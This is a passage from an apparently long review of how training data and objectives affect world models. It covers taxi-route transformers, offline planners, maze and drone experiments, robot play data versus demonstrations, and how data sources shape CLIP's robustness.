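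The experiments above change the data but not the training objective. Teoh, Tomar and colleagues (2025) instead kept the data fixed and changed the objective in *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models*. They argue that ordinary next-item prediction is partly responsible for incoherent maps. A transformer can look back at every earlier turn in a route, so it can predict the next one without condensing the route into a single record of the taxi's location. The network may therefore represent the same corner differently depending on the route taken to it.

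Teoh and colleagues' method, next-latent prediction, adds a second training task. A small extra network receives the transformer's current internal state and the next item, and predicts the transformer's next internal state. For a taxi route, that means predicting how the state changes after a given turn, as the dynamics model in a conventional world model does. They prove that if training succeeds perfectly on both tasks, the internal state contains everything from the past that helps to predict the future, though practical training can only approximate this.

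They tested the method on the Manhattan random walks, against ordinary next-item prediction and two methods that predict several items ahead:

| Training objective | Valid routes, no detours | Compression | Valid routes, 75% detours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Next item only | 97.0% | 0.65 | 85% |
| Multi-token prediction | 98.1% | 0.64 | 95% |
| JTP, another method that predicts several items | 97.1% | 0.32 | 87% |
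| Next-latent prediction | 98.7% | 0.71 | 95% |

The change of objective helped, but part of the improvement over the original experiment seems to have come from longer training. Teoh and colleagues went through the data six times instead of once, because they found that performance hadn't settled after one pass. Ordinary next-item training then reached 0.65 on compression and 85% on detours, compared with 0.50 and 74% in Vafa and colleagues' experiment. The comparison is rough because the figures come from separate training runs with different code, but it suggests that longer training on the same varied data improved the results at least as much as the new objective did.

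Multi-token prediction matched the new method on detours without improving compression. JTP had by far the worst compression score but still did slightly better than ordinary training on detours. So compression helps diagnose an incoherent map, but it doesn't reliably rank models by how well they handle detours.

A synthetic puzzle gives clearer evidence that the training objective can matter when the data is fixed. Several arms branch from a central point, and the model has to produce the path from the centre to a named endpoint. Only the first step requires looking ahead, because after that there is only one way to go. Ordinary training supplies the correct earlier steps, so a network can learn to follow an arm without learning how to choose the right one. All the methods used 200,000 training examples, but only next-latent prediction solved nearly every puzzle in all three layouts tested.

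The advantage was much smaller on ordinary language. Teoh and colleagues trained models with 1.3 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens of web text. The best next-latent model averaged 59.21% accuracy across a set of standard language tests, compared with 58.82% for ordinary training.

Every model in their Manhattan experiment trained on random walks, so the experiment doesn't test whether a better objective could make up for narrow expert data. In Vafa and colleagues' experiment, changing from noisy shortest paths to random walks raised compression from 0.05 to 0.50 and the share of valid routes under 75% detours from zero to 74%. When all the models trained on random walks, changing the objective raised compression from 0.65 to 0.71 and the share of valid routes from 85% to 95%. These gains start from different levels, so they don't measure the relative importance of data and objective.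 A more direct test would train models with each objective on both shortest paths and random walks, with the same number of tokens in each set.

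## What data does a model need to plan in unfamiliar settings?

The Manhattan and Othello tests compared models' predictions with known rules. A planner uses predictions to choose actions, so it needs accurate predictions in every situation its plans might reach. Nobody can list all those situations before training.

### How planning works with a learned model

Sobal, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Learning from Reward-Free Offline Data*, built a planner from an encoder and a dynamics model, with no decoder. Like the planners described earlier, it compares many imagined action sequences, starts to carry out the best one and soon plans again from a new image. It scores the sequences in three steps:

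1. The encoder h turns the current image s₀ into a state, z₀ = h(s₀), and turns an image of the goal into a goal state.
2. For each sequence, the dynamics model f predicts the resulting states one after another: z₁ = f(z₀, a₀), z₂ = f(z₁, a₁), and so on.
3. The program adds up the distances between the predicted states and the goal state. The total is the cost of that sequence, and the cheapest one is the best.

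Suppose the robot in the five-square corridor is on square 3 and has to reach square 5. The plan "right, right, right" leads to squares 4, 5 and 5, which are 1, 0 and 0 squares from the goal, for a total distance of 1. The plan "left, right, right" leads to squares 2, 3 and 4, for a total distance of 3 + 2 + 1 = 6. A model with no data about the wall might predict that the first plan ends on a nonexistent square 6, which would raise that plan's total to 2. The robot would still go right first and then plan again from a new image. A prediction error therefore does harm only if it changes which first action looks best.

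The usual alternative is to learn a policy directly from the recordings, without a model of the environment. This requires examples of actions that bring the agent closer to its goal. A random step to the left is a poor example of how to reach something on the right, but it still shows accurately what moving left does. A planner should therefore be able to use aimless recordings that would help a policy learner little.

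### Good, scarce and incomplete recordings

Sobal and colleagues tested this with 23 datasets from two simulated navigation environments. They compared their planner with five methods that learn policies. Four (HIQL, GCIQL, CRL and GCBC) learn which action to take to reach a given goal. The fifth, HILP, learns a map in which the distance between states corresponds to the number of steps between them, and a policy that can move in any direction on that map.

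In the simpler environment, a dot has to travel between two rooms through a door in the dividing wall. The standard dataset has 3 million steps, split into 91-step recordings in which the dot moves in roughly one direction. Sobal and colleagues call this good-quality data. It has long journeys and wide coverage, but no expert demonstrations. The dot passes through the door in about 35% of the recordings. In another dataset of the same size, the dot stays in one room throughout each recording, but the test still requires it to change rooms.

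| Method | Success with good data | Success when no recording passes the door |
|---|---|---|
| HILP | 100% | 100% |
| HIQL | 96.4% | 26.3% |
| GCIQL | 93.6% | 22.0% |
| CRL | 89.3% | 14.7% |
| GCBC | 86.0% | 8.4% |
| Planner | 79.6% | 34.4% |

When the training data was good, the planner did worse than the other methods. Sobal and colleagues suggest that it gains less from good routes because it learns only how the environment responds to actions. When the data contained no door crossings, the planner came second, but its lead over HIQL was small compared with the variation across three training runs.

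HILP's perfect score shows that a gap in coverage affects some learners more than others. Sobal and colleagues attribute the score to HILP's map of states, which makes recordings easy to join. The planner's measure of distance may also have hurt its performance, because its training doesn't make that distance equal the number of steps to the goal. Two points on opposite sides of a wall could therefore look close.

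The planner did better than most other methods when data was scarce or messy. With only a few thousand steps of data, it succeeded almost half the time, more often than any other method. When the recordings were cut to 16 steps, the four goal-reaching policies failed, because the longest test journeys take about 90 steps and no recording contained both the start and end of one. The planner and HILP could combine short recordings. They also did best when the recorded movement was completely random, which kept the dot within a small area in each recording. However, Sobal and colleagues tuned the planner's settings separately for each two-room dataset and kept the other methods' settings fixed, so tuning may explain some of the planner's advantage.

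The planner's clearest success was in unfamiliar mazes. Sobal and colleagues arranged walls at random on a 4-by-4 grid and recorded random actions in 5, 10, 20 or 40 layouts, for a total of one million steps per dataset. They tested every method on 40 new layouts. All six methods had reached at least 97% success when trained and tested on a single maze, but only the planner succeeded reliably in the new mazes, and did so even after training on just five layouts. HILP, which had crossed the unseen doorway every time, failed here. For this test, the researchers also tuned the other methods to each dataset.

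A likely reason is that routes differ between mazes, but the effects of pushing against a wall or moving across open floor stay the same. The planner's dynamics model was also a small convolutional network, which applies the same calculation to every part of an image, so its design suited rules that hold everywhere. However, planning in the two-room environment took 13.4 seconds per 200-step episode, about 100 times as long as running a learned policy. Sobal and colleagues also caution that they tested only simple navigation.

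### More places, or more time in each?

A larger maze study varied the number of mazes while keeping the amount of data fixed. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Context and Diversity Matter*, made four datasets of 320 million frames each, from either 128 or about 32,000 randomly generated mazes. The recordings were either 100 or 10,000 frames long. The model predicts the next frame from its context, a series of earlier frames and actions from the current maze.

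The table shows accuracy with 1,000 frames of context, in decibels of peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR), a standard measure of how closely two images match. An increase of 3 decibels means the squared error has roughly halved.

| Training mazes | Length of recordings | Training mazes, new recordings | New mazes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 128 | 100 frames | 22.02 | 19.67 |
| 128 | 10,000 frames | 25.65 | 21.54 |
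| 32,000 | 100 frames | 20.21 | 20.29 |
| 32,000 | 10,000 frames | 24.65 | 24.66 |

With long recordings, a model trained on the more varied dataset scored 3.1 decibels higher in new mazes and 1 decibel lower in familiar ones. With short recordings, it scored only 0.6 decibels higher in new mazes. The number of mazes therefore mattered much more when each recording was long enough to show how earlier views of a maze help predict later ones.

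Wang, Chen and colleagues explain this with two ways in which a model can use context. In environment recognition, the model works out which of its training environments most resembles the current one and predicts accordingly. In environment learning, it builds up its predictions from the context itself. With T frames of context, and under simplifying assumptions such as perfect knowledge of the current state, the errors have approximately these upper limits:

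- recognition: A/√T + the error of the best-matching training environment
- learning: B/√T

A increases with the number of training environments, and B with the complexity of the environment. Quadrupling the context halves both terms that contain T, but it doesn't reduce the error from an imperfect match between the new environment and a memorised one. If a model has memorised 128 mazes, its accuracy in a new maze is limited by how similar the closest of them is, however long it explores. Training on many environments makes recognition harder, which favours learning.

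Learning a new maze also takes time. With only one frame of context, the model trained on 128 mazes and long recordings was more accurate in new mazes than the one trained on 32,000 (17.54 against 16.37 decibels). By ten frames, the model trained on 32,000 mazes was more accurate, so a test of only the first prediction would have favoured the dataset with fewer mazes.

The range of environments matters as well as their number. Wang, Chen and colleagues also trained models on a simulated cart that balances a pole, varying gravity, the masses of the cart and pole, and the pole's length. A model trained on 8,000 versions from a narrow range did about as well as one trained on 16 versions from a wider range. The best model was trained on 8,000 versions from the wider range. With only four training versions, an early checkpoint did better in unfamiliar versions than the fully trained model, which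 suggests that longer training had led the model to rely on memory.

These tests measured predictions, but a study of simulated drones found a similar benefit for control. In *Flying on Imagination*, Zanatta, Malczyk and Alexis (2026) trained world models in a room with five obstacles and used each model's rollouts to train a policy. They then flew each policy 200 times in a room with ten randomly placed obstacles.

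| Obstacle positions in training | Success in the training setting | Success with ten obstacles |
|---|---|---|
| One fixed layout | 99.5% | 54.5% |
| Five fixed layouts | 88.5% | 55.5% |
| New positions each time, evenly spread | 92.5% | 72.0% |
| New positions each time, fully random | 88.0% | 67.0% |

The policy that looked best in its own setting did worst in the harder room. Training on five layouts was hardly better than training on one in that room, although it did help when five obstacles stood in new positions. Zanatta and colleagues suggest that the policy was harder to train with full randomness than with even spacing. But with 200 flights per policy, a difference of five percentage points could easily be chance, and each policy came from a single training run.

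### Finding where a model lacks coverage

More varied data helps most when it fills important gaps in the training data, so developers need a way to find those gaps. Hansen and Wang built the MMBench2 dataset for this purpose. It contains 427 hours of video from 210 simulated tasks, including walking, handling objects and arcade games, with every action and reward recorded. They trained a world model with 350 million parameters on 200 of the tasks and kept ten for testing.

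The recordings deliberately include poor performance. Programs mixed expert actions with random ones, reversed or repeated some actions, and switched between kinds of behaviour within an episode. When an expert resumes control after a random push, for example, the recording shows how to recover. People also recorded play data, which is varied interaction that includes failures and isn't aimed at completing one fixed task.

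Hansen and Wang have a separate test for each of the three types of hallucination described earlier:

- For perceptual hallucination, which comes from the encoder and decoder, they compare a frame with its own reconstruction.
- For action-marginalised hallucination, they swap actions between recordings and count the action as ignored if the prediction error rises by less than 10%.
- For scene-diverging hallucination, they count a rollout as divergent if it is no more accurate than repeating the last real frame.

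These tests require the real outcome, which a planner doesn't have. Hansen and Wang therefore developed three warning signals that use only the model's own output. The first decodes a predicted state into an image, encodes that image again and measures how much the state has changed. The model produces each prediction by refining random noise in several steps, and the second signal measures how much the estimate is still changing in the later steps. The third repeats the prediction from different random noise and measures how much the results differ. Hansen and Wang divide all three by the typical amount of motion in the scene, because scenes with more motion raise them even when the model is working well.

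On about 9,000 unseen recordings from the training tasks, higher signals went with less accurate rollouts, and each signal's rank correlation with accuracy was about 0.80 in magnitude. The signals also separated tasks with hallucinations from tasks without them. For divergent rollouts, they ranked an affected task above an unaffected one 92% to 94% of the time, but the amount of motion alone did so 93% of the time, so the signals added little. They were more useful for detecting ignored actions, where they scored 87% to 89% and motion scored 80%.

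The number of training frames for a task predicted either failure barely better than chance, at 60% for ignored actions and 53% for divergent rollouts. A developer therefore couldn't identify which tasks need more data from the frame count alone.

Hansen and Wang's simplest remedy was to continue training while sampling evenly across tasks instead of frames. On unseen recordings from the 200 training tasks, rollouts improved by an average of 0.88 decibels, equivalent to about 18% less squared error. The model also became more responsive to actions. The results don't include a model given the same extra training with the original sampling, so longer training could account for part of the gain.

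Sampling the data evenly did not improve rollouts in the ten new tasks, which were more than 12 decibels worse than repeating the last frame both before and after the change. Like importance weighting, even sampling can't add situations that the dataset lacks.

### Which fifty recordings help most?

For the ten new tasks, Hansen and Wang compared several ways of collecting more data. They recorded 50 episodes per task with each method, for both the new tasks and ten familiar ones, and fine-tuned the model on these episodes. A planner then used each fine-tuned model to attempt the tasks. Scores run from 0 to 1, and rollout accuracy is again relative to repeating the last frame.

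| Fine-tuning data | Rollout accuracy, new tasks (dB) | Planning score, new tasks | Planning score, familiar tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | −12.52 | 0.276 | 0.256 |
| No action taken | +0.66 | 0.163 | 0.316 |
| Random actions | +2.66 | 0.228 | 0.286 |
| Curiosity | +3.00 | 0.325 | 0.332 |
| Expert | +2.84 | 0.362 | 0.355 |
| Human play | +3.89 | 0.362 | 0.384 |
| All combined | +4.02 | 0.390 | 0.308 |

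For comparison, acting at random without a model scored 0.118 on the new tasks. In the curiosity method, the program simulated many action sequences and carried out the one with the highest warning signal, so it collected data where the model seemed least reliable. This method reached about 90% of the expert score without an expert. Human play matched expert data on the new tasks even though the players weren't pursuing the tasks' goals. The combined dataset scored highest on these tasks, but it contained several times as many recordings.

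Random data improved rollouts by 15 decibels but lowered the planning score from 0.276 to 0.228. Hansen and Wang offer two general reasons: random actions don't guarantee broad coverage, and a task's goal usually involves a small set of situations in which accuracy matters most. In one of the new tasks, catching a ball in a cup, random movements would produce many recordings of the ball swinging and few of it landing in the cup. The model could therefore become much better at predicting the swing without learning what a successful catch looks like.

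This explains why random data might not help, but not why it would make planning worse. Fine-tuning may have damaged other parts of the system that the planner uses. The planner scores plans with a learned reward predictor, and training on recordings with few rewards could lead that predictor to predict none. The planner also starts its search from actions suggested by a policy trained to imitate recorded behaviour. If fine-tuning updated that policy, random recordings would have pulled its suggestions towards zero, the average of random actions in both directions. The planner considers only 32 candidates at a time, so a poor starting point could matter. But random data, and even recordings with no actions, raised the scores on familiar tasks, which counts against any explanation based on general damage. Hansen and Wang didn't test these possibilities separately.

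The drop could also be chance, because each score is an average of only three episodes on each of ten tasks. A fall of 0.048 equals about one and a half of those 30 episodes changing from a perfect score to zero. The difference between curiosity and expert data is even smaller. The order also changed on familiar tasks, where the combined dataset did worse than human play alone. The experiment gives reasonable evidence that the kind of recording matters, but it can't establish a precise ranking.

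The rollout measurements also have a weakness, because they favour models trained on behaviour similar to the test recordings. Half of those recordings came from experts and half from human play. Training on random data gave better rollouts than training on expert data when the test used only human play (3.59 against 3.04 decibels), but worse rollouts when it used only expert recordings (1.74 against 2.64).

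Most of the improvement in rollouts came from fixing perception. When Hansen and Wang fine-tuned only the dynamics model on random data, rollouts still scored more than 11 decibels below the frozen frame, because the encoder and decoder couldn't represent the new scenes. The best ready-made encoder and decoder, trained on far more video, reconstructed those scenes about as well as familiar ones without any fine-tuning. A developer might therefore use general video to train perception and reserve targeted recordings for teaching the model what actions do. These results all come from simulators, and Hansen and Wang leave open whether they apply to much larger models or to real robots with noisy sensors.

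A separate comparison, with much more data, supports the use of curiosity for prediction. In *Exploration-Driven Generative Interactive Environments*, Savov, Kazemi and colleagues first trained a world model on random play from many platform games. They then fine-tuned it on one game at a time, using 10,000 sessions from either a random player or an agent rewarded for finding scenes where the model's predictions were uncertain. In all three games tested, the agent's data made rollouts more accurate, by 2.9 to 7.4 decibels. It also made the model respond better to the controls. The agent learned to move forward and get past obstacles, whereas random play rarely gets far into a level. The test sessions came from players trained to score well, so the test also favoured data from further into the game. Savov and colleagues didn't test planning.

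### Making use of an uncurated archive

Collecting targeted data requires access to the environment, but many laboratories already have large archives of recordings. Zhao, Scannell and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Reinforcement Learning by Guiding World Models with Non-Curated Data*, trained a world model on recordings that varied in quality, had no reward labels and came from several types of robot. They then fine-tuned the model while an agent practised a new task.

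Fine-tuning alone failed to speed up learning on many tasks, particularly those where an agent seldom finds a reward by chance. Zhao and colleagues attribute this to a distribution shift. An untrained agent's early attempts look very different from the archive, so the model must predict what happens in situations that its training covered poorly. Fine-tuning the model on a narrow set of clumsy attempts could also overwrite useful knowledge from the archive.

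Their method makes two changes. Experience rehearsal finds recordings in the archive that are relevant to the new task and mixes them into the fine-tuning data. Replaying everything wasn't practical, because Zhao and colleagues had about 100 times as much data as earlier work of this kind, much of it from unrelated tasks. Execution guidance steers the agent towards situations where the model's uncertainty is low, which helps the agent benefit from the coverage the model already has. Curiosity does the opposite, improving the model's coverage by steering the agent towards situations where uncertainty is high.

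With both changes and a limited amount of practice, the method achieved nearly twice the total score of methods that learned from scratch, across 72 camera-based control tasks and six types of body. That comparison measures the combined benefit of the archive and the changes, so it leaves open whether a cleaner archive would have worked better. The data was "non-curated" only during pretraining, since rehearsal selects recordings by relevance. This selection happens after the new task is known, so the rest of the archive can stay intact for tasks that nobody has thought of yet.

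## Should robot training data include failures?

Developers have trained most video world models for robot arms on demonstrations, in which a person steers the arm by remote control until it completes a task. They originally collected these recordings to teach policies by imitation, where copying only successes makes sense. A world model also has to predict what happens when an action goes wrong.

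### How accurate recordings can teach false success

Suppose a robot arm tries to pick up a carrot 100 times with its gripper 1 centimetre off centre. It succeeds 60 times, and the carrot slips out the other 40. If a developer deletes the failed attempts, a model trained on the remaining 60 recordings will learn that an off-centre grasp always works. Deleting records by outcome therefore has the same effect as mislabelling them, even though every remaining recording is accurate.

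Skilled operators can cause a related problem even if nobody deletes any recordings. They rarely close the gripper 3 centimetres to one side of the carrot, so their recordings may not include a single complete miss. Two rules then fit the data equally well: the carrot rises when the gripper closes around it, or the carrot rises whenever the gripper closes. A model that learns the second rule will show the carrot rising with an empty gripper. A planner using that model has no basis for ranking a careful grasp above a careless one.

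*PlayWorld* (Yin, Mei et al., 2026) calls this "hallucinated success" and found it to be the most common error in models trained on human-collected data.

### Letting a robot play unattended

Their remedy was to let a robot arm generate its own play data:

1. A vision-language model, which takes in images and text, looks at the table through a camera and writes a short instruction, such as "Put the carrot in the white bowl."
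2. A vision-language-action model, which turns images and instructions into movements, attempts the task.
3. The vision-language model looks at the result and writes another instruction.

The system deliberately varies the wording of its instructions. Small changes, such as "slide" instead of "put", can make the arm behave quite differently, so the recordings include missed grasps, slips and collisions. Limits on each joint prevent violent movements. When an object drifts towards the edge of the arm's reach, the vision-language model instructs the arm to bring it back. The system ran for up to eight hours without supervision.

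Yin and colleagues considered sending the robot wherever the world model was most uncertain, as curiosity methods had done successfully in simulation. They found this hard to do reliably on a real robot, partly because the world model would need frequent updates with new data.

### Six hours of each kind of data

The main comparison was between copies of one video model that had already been trained on a large robot dataset. One copy was fine-tuned on six hours of human demonstrations, another on six hours of human play, in which operators handled the objects freely, and a third on six hours of robot play. The objects were a bowl, a carrot and a toy polar bear, two blocks, and a towel.

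The researchers tested the models on 533 clips, mostly from more than 20 robot policies. Each model received the short opening of a clip and the robot's real actions, then predicted the remaining frames. The researchers measured error with LPIPS (learned perceptual image patch similarity), which passes the predicted and real frames through a neural network trained on images and compares the network's internal features. Lower scores mean the frames look more alike.

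| Training data | Success | Missed grasp | Slide | Slip | Deformation | Collision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human demonstrations, 6 hours | 0.084 | 0.080 | 0.090 | 0.090 | 0.108 | 0.086 |
| Human play, 6 hours | 0.086 | 0.071 | 0.089 | 0.088 | 0.100 | 0.080 |
| Robot play, 6 hours | 0.082 | 0.066 | 0.077 | 0.078 | 0.099 | 0.074 |
| Robot play, 30 hours | 0.071 | 0.064 | 0.073 | 0.072 | 0.094 | 0.076 |
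| Robot play, 30 hours, with curriculum | 0.070 | 0.066 | 0.071 | 0.070 | 0.093 | 0.072 |

With six hours of data, training on robot play instead of human demonstrations reduced error by 17.5% on missed grasps and 14% on collisions, but only 2% on successful attempts. This is the pattern to expect if the demonstrations lacked examples of failure. A test of only successful attempts would have shown almost no difference.

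The test may favour robot play because 122 of the 533 clips came from π0.5, the same family of vision-language-action models that collected the play data. Robot play's advantage on collisions also depends on the measure. On peak signal-to-noise ratio, where higher is better, robot play scored 24.61 decibels and human demonstrations scored 24.67. On missed grasps, robot play was still ahead by the same measure, at 24.83 to 24.37.

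The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of failures either, because robot play also differs from demonstrations in who controls the arm and how varied the tasks are. Yin and colleagues don't report a cleaner test, which would replace the failed attempts in the robot play with the same amount of successful play and train another model.

### More hours and a different order

Increasing robot play from six to 30 hours helped most with successes, where the error fell by 13%. It fell by only 3% on missed grasps and rose slightly on collisions, two of the outcomes where switching from demonstrations to play had helped most. One likely reason is that much of the play data shows very similar movements, with unusual contacts scattered among them. Yin and colleagues warn that a model can overfit to the simple patterns and miss the rare ones.

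They tried to correct this with a curriculum, meaning a planned order of training examples. It uses successful demonstrations as a reference:

1. An image network converts short stretches of the demonstrations into lists of numbers, and a clustering program sorts these into five typical stages for each task.
2. Each stretch of play receives a score equal to its distance from the nearest typical stage.
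3. The program sorts the play into five ranks, from most to least similar to a successful demonstration.
4. Training begins with half of its samples from the most similar rank and 5% from each of the two least similar ranks. By the end, the most similar rank supplies 10% and the two least similar ranks supply 25% each.

This curriculum orders and weights the data instead of deleting any. A web-text filter based on a similar score would discard the least similar material, whereas this curriculum eventually draws half of its training samples from that material.

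The curriculum's benefit was small. With the same 30 hours of data, it reduced the error on collisions from 0.076 to 0.072 and on slips from 0.072 to 0.070, but increased the error on missed grasps from 0.064 to 0.066. Yin and colleagues call the advantage substantial, though they also found that the curriculum's settings noticeably affected the model's quality.

A wider range of objects made a bigger difference. Yin and colleagues trained models on none, a third, two thirds or all of a collection of objects, then tested them on fruit and blocks absent from training. Using the whole collection reduced LPIPS by 29% for the fruit and 35% for the blocks, compared with using none of it. The first third of the objects accounted for more than two thirds of each improvement. They don't say whether they kept the hours of training data fixed, so some of the gain could come from having more data.

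### Whether better predictions lead to better decisions

A world model that predicts failures well should help distinguish good policies from bad ones. To test this, Yin and colleagues ran 18 policies 20 times each on the real robot and 50 times each in every world model. Success rates in the model trained on robot play had a correlation of 0.88 with real success rates, higher than for the models trained on human data. This makes the model useful for ranking policies, but it could still overestimate all their success rates. The real rates are also imprecise, since a 50% success rate over 20 attempts has a standard error of about 11 percentage points.

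Human play gave the worst results in this test and often led to blurry predictions, even though it had beaten demonstrations on all five kinds of imperfect outcome in the earlier test. Yin and colleagues suggest that people playing freely produce movements unlike those of a robot policy. Including failures in training data may therefore help little if they aren't the kind that policies cause. In the abstract, Yin and colleagues claim improvements of up to 40% over human-collected data in predicting failures and evaluating policies, but don't name the measure.

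Two policies, each trained on fewer than ten demonstrations, also practised in the world model. This improved their success on the real robot by up to 65%, but the paper's introduction measures that gain against the original policy, while its results section measures it against practice in the world model trained on demonstrations. Practice in the demonstration-trained model helped less and sometimes reduced success on the real robot, because the policies exploited failures that the model wrongly treated as successes.

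### The case for throwing failures away

*WoW* (Chi, Jia and colleagues, 2025) instead removed task failures from its training data, along with severe collisions, simulator malfunctions and periods when nothing moved. This filtering discarded about 75% of the raw data. The remaining 2 million or so clips, totalling more than 7,300 hours, were used to train a robot video model with up to 14 billion parameters.

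These exclusions have different effects. Deleting simulator malfunctions removes outcomes that physics doesn't allow, and deleting long periods of inactivity removes mostly repetition. But a recording of a failed grasp or a collision can be accurate, and it may be the only evidence of what that action does. Chi and colleagues report only the total amount deleted, so the share of each category is unknown.

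Their choice to delete failures makes more sense for their main use of the model. WoW receives an image and a written instruction, then generates a video of a robot carrying out the instruction. Another network infers which movements would produce that video. The video has to show a successful attempt, and training on failed attempts labelled with the same instruction could teach WoW to generate failures. A model that evaluates proposed actions must instead predict what a particular movement will do. Chi and colleagues also adapt WoW to predict video from robot actions, and for that purpose deleting failures could create the false confidence described above.

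WoW argues that careful curation works better than raw scale, but supports this by citing earlier research. Its main experiments vary the amount of data, the size of the model and the starting video model, but don't compare filtered and unfiltered recordings. WoW's good results therefore don't show that removing failures helped.

The experiments on dataset size suggest that discarding recordings could reduce performance. Increasing the training set from 30,000 to 600,000 clips raised the overall score on one benchmark from 0.36 to 0.51, and scores on the hardest tasks in another benchmark were still improving at 2 million clips. However, the smallest set came from a single source and the larger ones from several, so the variety of the data increased along with the amount.

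In one demonstration, WoW was given a prompt about a block far too heavy to lift, and it generated a video of the gripper straining while the block stayed on the table. But a language model had already worked out these consequences and described them in the prompt. The video therefore shows that WoW can depict a failure described in its prompt, which is easier than predicting one from an action.

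### Variety without failures

Recordings can vary widely and still show mostly competent behaviour. Ye, Ge and colleagues (2026) tested this kind of variety in *World Action Models are Zero-shot Policies*, using DreamZero, a model that predicts future video and the robot's actions together. They trained one version on 500 hours of varied activity from places such as homes, shops and offices, and another on 500 hours of repeated demonstrations of 70 tasks, with objects in similar positions each time.

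In unfamiliar places with unfamiliar objects, the version trained on varied data averaged 50% task progress, compared with 33% for the other. Task progress gives partial credit, so these figures aren't success rates. The standard errors were 6.3 and 4.2 percentage points, so chance is unlikely to explain the whole difference. Ye and colleagues suggest that DreamZero had already learned much from web video about how scenes change, and mainly needed to learn which robot movements produce which changes. Repeated demonstrations show relatively few of these connections.

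Both datasets were 500 hours long, so the amount of data can't explain the difference. But the comparison covers only easy tasks, mostly picking up and placing objects, and doesn't test whether failures help. Ye and colleagues also warn that broad data may contain too few examples of tasks that need sub-centimetre precision, such as inserting a key.

Variety can even hurt when data is scarce. *WoMAP* (2025) describes a robot that moves its camera to find a named object, using a world model to predict how each movement will change the view. In a simulated kitchen, the researchers kept the number of recorded camera paths fixed and varied the number of object arrangements they came from. With 100 or 200 paths, success fell as the number of arrangements rose. With more paths, additional arrangements tended to help, although there was no strong relationship overall.

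If 100 paths cover 50 arrangements, each arrangement has only two, which may be too few for the model to learn how an arrangement's appearance changes as the camera moves. As in the maze experiments, variety seems to help most when there is enough data from each place, so a developer with a small budget might do better to record a few places thoroughly. But the *WoMAP* result comes from one easy simulated environment where the robot never touches anything, so it can't be used to decide how many failed grasps a dataset should contain.

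### Can a different model make up for the data?

In unfamiliar situations, the choice of model and training objective might matter more than the data. Wang, Deng and colleagues argue in their survey that generative world models learn visual patterns instead of physical laws. If they are right, adding failures to the training data would only give these models more patterns to reproduce, and developers might need a different kind of model.

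DreamZero's results offer some evidence that the type of model matters. Ye and colleagues trained vision-language-action models, which predict actions but not future video, on the same 500 hours of varied data. These models made 0% task progress at both 5 billion and 14 billion parameters, whereas DreamZero reached 21% and 50% at those sizes. Changing the type of model made a larger difference than changing from repetitive to varied data.

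But DreamZero also started from a model trained on web video, while the others started from models trained on still images and text. Some of DreamZero's advantage may come from this earlier training on video of moving objects.

A larger experiment also shows that training data can considerably affect how well vision-language-action models perform. On familiar tasks in new places, models without earlier robot training made almost no progress. The best model pretrained on thousands of hours of robot data reached 27.4%, compared with 62.2% for DreamZero. Ye and colleagues don't report training vision-language-action models on the 500 hours of repetitive data, so the experiment doesn't show whether such models benefit from variety.

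Even a better model can't recover information that its data doesn't contain. In the carrot example, the 60 successful recordings would look the same whether the developer had deleted 40 failures or none. To estimate the real success rate, a model would need evidence from elsewhere, such as web videos of people dropping things or a few recordings of the robot dropping them.

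## Does filtering web data improve generalisation, and does the gain last?

Web data can fill gaps in a robot's own recordings, but developers rarely train on a web crawl without filtering it first. They often delete 90% or more of it, which can remove unusual situations along with the junk.

### Measuring robustness to new kinds of image

Researchers have measured the effect of web data on out-of-distribution accuracy most directly in image-text models. The best known is CLIP, which OpenAI trained on 400 million captioned images. CLIP learns to give an image and its caption similar internal representations, so it can classify a photograph by comparing it with phrases such as "a photo of a duck". It does a job similar to a world model's encoder, but it isn't a world model because it doesn't predict what happens next.

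The standard tests start from ImageNet, a collection of photographs sorted into 1,000 classes of object. Other test sets use different images of the same kinds of object. ImageNet-V2 has new photographs gathered in nearly the same way, ImageNet-Sketch has black-and-white sketches, ImageNet-R has paintings, sculptures and other renditions, and ObjectNet has objects photographed from odd angles against unusual backgrounds.

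Models that do better on ImageNet usually do better on these sets too, so a high score on sketches may only reflect a generally accurate model. Effective robustness corrects for this. Fang, Ilharco and colleagues (2022), in *Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)*, define it with a curve, β, which they fit to ordinary ImageNet-trained models. The curve predicts accuracy on the new test set from accuracy on ImageNet. For any other model:

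effective robustness = accuracy on the new test set − β(accuracy on ImageNet)

Most ImageNet-trained models lose about 12 percentage points on ImageNet-V2, while CLIP models lose about 6. If one model of each kind scores 75% on ImageNet, the ImageNet-trained model should score about 63% on ImageNet-V2 and the CLIP model about 69%. That 6-point difference is the CLIP model's effective robustness. An ImageNet-trained model that scores 85% on ImageNet might score 73% on ImageNet-V2, more than either, but its effective robustness would still be zero because it loses the usual 12 points.

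### What made CLIP robust?

CLIP differed from earlier models in several ways at once, so Fang and colleagues examined five possible causes of its robustness:

- Size of the training set: earlier research had found that training on a random subset of the same data lowers accuracy but leaves effective robustness unchanged.
- Captions in training: Fang and colleagues recovered the original Flickr text for 463,622 ImageNet images. They trained some models on the captions and others on class labels for the same images. Both kinds had about the same effective robustness, and neither came close to CLIP.
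- Wording of the phrases used to classify images: different phrases changed accuracy but gave no real gain in robustness.
- The training objective: other methods that learn by comparing pairs of images had little or no effective robustness when trained on ImageNet.
- The choice of images: this made a large difference.

The main evidence on the last point came from YFCC, a set of 15 million Flickr images. Fang and colleagues trained a network on the images alone, then fine-tuned it on the 11% of images whose captions contained the name of exactly one ImageNet class. Its accuracy was 35.7% on ImageNet and averaged 18.8% on the shifted test sets, compared with 37.9% and 19.9% for a CLIP model trained on all the captions. The two models had similar effective robustness.

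Fang and colleagues attribute CLIP's robustness to a more diverse set of training images. Their experiments provide stronger evidence that the images matter than that diversity matters, because ImageNet and YFCC also differ in how people took and selected the pictures.

In the same paper, keeping only images with English captions reduced the captioned ImageNet set from 464,000 images to 367,000. Accuracy fell from 31.5% to 26.5% on ImageNet and also fell on all five shifted test sets. The cleaner captions didn't make up for the lost images.

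### Why mixing sources can dilute robustness

In *Quality Not Quantity*, Nguyen, Ilharco and colleagues (2022) tested six web sources of 5 to 15 million image-caption pairs each, separately and in combination. No single source was best on every test. The stock-photo site Shutterstock gave the best results on sketches, and Reddit gave the highest effective robustness on ObjectNet. Wikipedia, the most carefully edited source, didn't consistently beat sources with little filtering.

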